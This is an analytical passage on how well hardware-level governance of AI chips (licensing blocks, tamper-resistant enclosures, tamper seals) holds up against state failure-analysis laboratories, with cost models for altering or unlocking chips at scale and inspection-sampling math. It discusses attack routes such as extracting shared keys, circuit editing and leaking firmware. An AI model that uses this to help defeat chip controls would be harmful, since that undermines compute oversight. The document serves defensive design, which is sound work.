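Chipmakers need ways to inspect and modify chips for failure analysis, and O'Gara and colleagues write that these methods make it easier for attackers to do the same. They add that electron microscopes and focused ion beams are getting cheaper. However, smaller features, more metal layers and advanced packaging make it harder for attackers to find a particular security circuit. O'Gara and colleagues cite no source for the statement about failure analysis, and they don't mention China in it. They base it on their own expertise and on an August 2024 workshop that included hardware-security researchers. It is plausible because failure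 analysis and attacks use the same instruments.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, gives the most explicit account of state laboratories. It sorts attackers into three tiers. Companies that want to avoid costs or reporting mostly look for flaws in software and licensing logic. Well-resourced non-state groups can also attack some chips physically. States with specialized failure-analysis laboratories can realistically edit circuits, probe chips and reverse engineer whole designs. Ansari says that these state attacks "do not scale" because working on thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible, but gives no figures or source for that claim. The paper cites one assessment that puts China's chip manufacturing generations behind in key areas and another that documents rapid progress, but it doesn't connect that manufacturing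 to laboratories.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designs mainly against a well-funded non-state group, such as a secret project with a budget of $1 billion. Petrie treats a state that openly tries to unlock chips as the "ambitious" case. Such a state might help design or make the chips, know secret weaknesses in the cryptography, and already own the tools for sophisticated physical attacks. In the threat model, Petrie names no country and gives no source for the budget.

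*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls for a sealed enclosure around each AI chip that could resist even highly motivated states, though it concedes that early versions may be less secure. The second part of that study, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), concludes that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate. Four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, hold the highest grade under the U.S. certification scheme. Nobody has publicly broken them, but that is weak evidence that states can't, because states rarely publish their successes.

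These works are not independent of one another. Petrie wrote or co-wrote three of them, Onni Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS report and the enclosure proposal, and Ansari's review relies on all three of those proposals. Where they describe the attacker, none cites evidence about a Chinese laboratory. They assume a capable state as a precaution. Their agreement therefore adds little to what is known about China's ability. They are more useful for working out how much a capable laboratory could achieve.

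### Understanding, extracting and altering

An analyst could have three different aims, and each makes different demands on a laboratory.

**Understanding a mechanism** means learning how it works. The analyst can destroy samples and has to do the work only once per chip model. The work requires reverse engineering as well as the delayering and imaging that SMIC's engineers practice. Understanding alone should help an attacker very little if the control is well designed. Petrie and colleagues want their design to be fully open source so that rival states can check it, which means it has to stay secure after everyone understands it. Many hardware makers keep their protections secret, so detailed knowledge of their chips' circuitry would help an attacker more.

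**Extracting a secret** means reading something the chip is meant to hide, usually a cryptographic key. Location verification, for example, fails if an attacker can copy a chip's key. Destroying the chip may be acceptable, but the analyst has to get the key before any defenses erase it. This is harder than imaging because some designs don't store the key in readable form and instead recreate it only when the chip needs it.

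**Altering a chip** means changing it so that the control no longer works. The chip has to survive and run reliably, and the analyst has to repeat the work on every chip. Altering a chip depends on circuit edit, the skill for which public evidence from China is weakest. Petrie argues that features on chips below 7 nm are too small for the most common editing tools. This is a real obstacle but not an absolute one, since engineers have edited 7 nm chips.

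A state could also try to alter the design before manufacturing. Ansari considers this a more serious threat than laboratory attacks because one hidden flaw would affect an entire production run. To alter an Nvidia chip, China would need access to Nvidia, TSMC or a packaging plant. Spies or dishonest employees could help much more with that than SMIC's failure analysts, who would contribute little. Failure analysis would instead help the defenders. Petrie proposes that they take apart and image a random sample of finished chips to look for unauthorized changes.

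### When one success serves many chips

The cost of defeating a control has a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of chips. If the initial study takes F hours and each chip then takes c hours, unlocking N chips takes

F + N × c hours, or F / N + c hours per chip.

If all chips of a model share a secret that unlocks them, c is close to zero. A very large study of 100,000 hours would then average out to 10 hours per chip for 10,000 chips, or six minutes per chip for a million. If each chip has its own secret, c stays the same no matter how many chips the laboratory has already unlocked.

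If the program that checks licenses contains an error, whoever finds it may be able to exploit it on every chip that runs the program, just as they could with a secret shared by all the chips. The manufacturer can sometimes fix such an error with an update, but a flaw in the circuits may last until the next generation of chips.

A unique key for each chip doesn't help if the key only protects something all the chips share. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes an enclosure that destroys a chip's unique key when someone opens it, so the chip can no longer decrypt the firmware it needs to run. Attackers would need only one usable copy of that firmware for all their chips, and one employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

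Licensing can work without any secret on the chip. In Petrie's main design, each security block generates a random number and sends it to the authorizer, which signs a license for that number only. The block checks the signature with a public key, which can be used to verify licenses but not to create them, so reading everything on the chip would not reveal how to make new ones. Anyone who stole the authorizer's private key could unlock every chip that accepts licenses signed with it, but stealing it would take espionage or hacking rather than chip analysis. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to approve each use of the key and using different keys for different batches of chips.

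Manufacturers can also limit how long a successful study remains useful and how many chips it applies to. O'Gara and colleagues put the working life of an AI accelerator at around three years. If a laboratory needed 18 months to study a new chip, the first ones sold would be halfway through their working life, although owners who can't buy replacements may keep chips running longer. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest varying the design. With five equally common designs, a successful study of one would apply to only a fifth of the chips.

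The size of the enclosure matters as well, because opening one gives access to everything inside. One enclosure around a rack of 72 Nvidia chips would be easier to build than 72 small ones, but 10,000 chips would then sit in only 139 enclosures. Even if each enclosure took 80 hours to defeat, defeating all of them would take about 11,000 hours, or little more than an hour per chip.

### Does working on chips one by one scale?

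Ansari's claim that it doesn't can be tested with rough numbers. Petrie wants to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. Suppose a laboratory already knows what to do and needs eight hours on one instrument for each chip. None of the assessments gives a time per chip, so eight hours is an assumption, roughly in line with EAG Laboratories' statement that an ordinary circuit edit takes hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take 80,000 hours of instrument time, or about nine instruments running day and night for a year.

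The result changes greatly if the control consists of many blocks that the laboratory has to alter one at a time. Petrie proposes thousands of blocks per chip. The table uses 1,000 blocks and shows how many instruments would have to run for a year.

| Assumed work per chip | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alteration, 8 hours | 9 | 91 | 913 |
| 1,000 blocks, 5 minutes each | 95 | 951 | 9,510 |
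| 1,000 blocks, 8 hours each | 9,100 | 91,000 | 913,000 |

If a single alteration is enough, Ansari's claim looks wrong for 10,000 chips. Nine instruments, at an assumed $5 million each, would cost $45 million, or $4,500 per chip. Staff would add to that, but the chips cost about $60,000 each. EAG says it repeats successful edits on hundreds of chips, and a state could pay for a larger version of the same service.

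The claim is more convincing for larger numbers of chips. Leading developers train their models on more than 100,000 H100s, according to O'Gara and colleagues. Altering that many chips in a year would take 91 instruments, which a rich state could afford but might struggle to import and staff. Altering the two million chips in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate would take about 1,800 instruments.

With 1,000 blocks at eight hours each, editing even 10,000 chips would require 9,100 instrument-years, which is not feasible. But that total is probably too high, because much of an ordinary edit is spent preparing the chip and finding the right place, and an operator would not have to start again for every block. At five minutes per block, the job would need 95 instruments for a year. They would cost $475 million at the assumed price, nearly doubling the price of each chip, and the 10,000 chips would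 cost another $600 million. The total slightly exceeds the $1 billion budget of Petrie's main attacker, but a determined state might still pay it.

A low success rate could stop such a state even if its instruments were adequate. If each alteration leaves the chip intact with probability p, a chip that needs n alterations survives with probability pⁿ. With n = 1,000 and p = 99 percent, only about one chip in 23,000 would survive. If p were 99.9 percent, about 37 percent of chips would survive. For half the chips to survive 1,000 alterations, no more than about one alteration in 1,400 could ruin a chip. Petrie's design makes such accidents more likely because it places the security transistors right beside circuits that the chip needs for its calculations.

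Even if each chip needs only one alteration, the ruined chips can cost more than the work of altering them. If half the attempts ruined the chip, the laboratory would need 18 instruments and 20,000 chips to get 10,000 that work. The extra instruments would cost $45 million, and the ruined chips $600 million.

Much therefore depends on whether the many-block design works in practice, and so far it exists only on paper. Petrie says in one place that an attacker has to defeat every block, but in another that a majority is enough. If 500 of 1,000 blocks were enough, the laboratory would have half as much work, and at p = 99 percent about one chip in 150 would survive instead of one in 23,000.

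Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for each block, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. Ansari doubts that blocks this small have enough room for circuits that resist eavesdropping and deliberately induced errors. But even blocks four times as large would occupy only 2 percent of the chip, so the objection affects how much of the chip the design uses more than whether it is feasible.

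### What designers should assume

If China's ability is high, designers should expect that its laboratories can read any secret on a chip they hold and change any single circuit. A good design would limit each success to one chip. That requires a separate key for each chip, nothing valuable that all chips share, and a lock spread over many circuits. Designers should also assume that some chips that inspectors cannot reach will eventually run without controls.

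If the ability is moderate, a laboratory can understand the mechanism and extract a few secrets, but can't alter chips reliably. Shared secrets are still unacceptable, because a few extractions would be enough to unlock every chip. But protection that only slows the laboratory down becomes much more worthwhile. If it raises the work per chip from 8 hours to 80, the laboratory needs 91 instruments instead of nine for the same 10,000 chips.

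If China's ability to analyze foreign AI chips is unknown, as it mostly is now, designers should assume it is high when they make choices they can't change later. They can't replace the arrangement of keys and circuits after manufacturing, so a mistake would last for the life of the chip. It is reasonable to start from a moderate estimate for choices they can adjust as they learn more, such as how long licenses last, how often inspectors visit and how many chips go to risky destinations.

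The long development time makes the cautious choice more attractive. CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covers only development, and Ansari adds another four years for the new chips to become sufficiently widespread. A program that started at the end of 2026 would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Its chips would have to withstand analysis by Chinese laboratories in the 2030s, and SMIC's current products are a poor guide to what those laboratories will be able to do.

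Controls that rely on existing chips are weaker. Some proposals for verifying how chips are used depend on Nvidia's confidential computing, a hardware protection that Nvidia doesn't claim can withstand sophisticated physical tampering, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Ansari cites a RAND report that reaches a similar conclusion about the H100. Such controls may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would have trouble hiding a major effort to break them, but they shouldn't be the only safeguard on chips that a hostile state can take into its own laboratories.

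Governments could replace some of this guesswork with measurements. CNAS recommended programs in which outsiders attack the mechanisms, starting with a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of current AI chips. The Commerce Department could also pay an experienced failure-analysis laboratory to attack a prototype and record how many hours and chips it used. This would give rough values for F, c and the success rate, at least for one competent team, and would be far more useful to a designer than another estimate of SMIC's yield. CNAS also proposed flexible export licenses that depend on a chip's security features and its destination, so better test results could let a manufacturer sell in more markets.

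A breakable control can still be useful if breaking it is less attractive than the alternatives, and China has several alternatives. Petrie and colleagues note that a state able to make its own chips can leave an agreement by producing chips without controls. Huawei's expected output of 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026 is 150 times the 10,000 chips in the example, though many foreign chips are more powerful. While smugglers can obtain accelerators without built-in controls, a state has even less reason to use scarce instruments and analysts to unlock chips that have them.

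### Where tamper evidence is enough

A tamper-evident chip lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that somebody has interfered with it, but doesn't prevent the interference. Ansari considers tamper evidence the right standard against states, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks that countries don't divert nuclear material. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests seals and cameras like those used in nuclear monitoring. Skilled attackers can defeat some older seals, but would probably struggle to do so unnoticed on a large share of a data center's chips.

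Inspectors don't have to check every chip. If someone has altered a share s of the chips and inspectors examine n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ,

assuming they always recognize tampering. In a data center with 10,000 chips, of which 500 have been altered, a sample of 60 would expose the operation with a probability of 95 percent. An operator who fears being caught would probably not try it.

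If someone took only ten of the 10,000 chips for study, the same inspection would have about a 6 percent chance of finding any of them, and the operator could claim that the missing chips had broken down. Inspectors can counter this by demanding the remains of every failed chip and investigating any chip that stops sending a regular signal that all is well. But if the chips share a valuable secret, inspectors may discover the theft only after it has compromised all of them. Tamper evidence therefore works best on chips with separate keys, because an attacker has to tamper with many chips to gain much.

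It also requires that inspectors can visit, that the operator has something to lose, and that nobody needs to stop the misuse immediately. Cloud providers outside China that buy Nvidia's chips legally could meet these conditions. They have known addresses and depend on future deliveries, and the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act would accept on-site audits. China could also meet them under an agreement that gave inspectors access to declared data centers.

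Smuggled chips in an undeclared Chinese data center meet none of these conditions. A broken seal has no effect if nobody inspects it, so only controls that keep working while the attacker has the chips, such as an expiring license, can limit their use.
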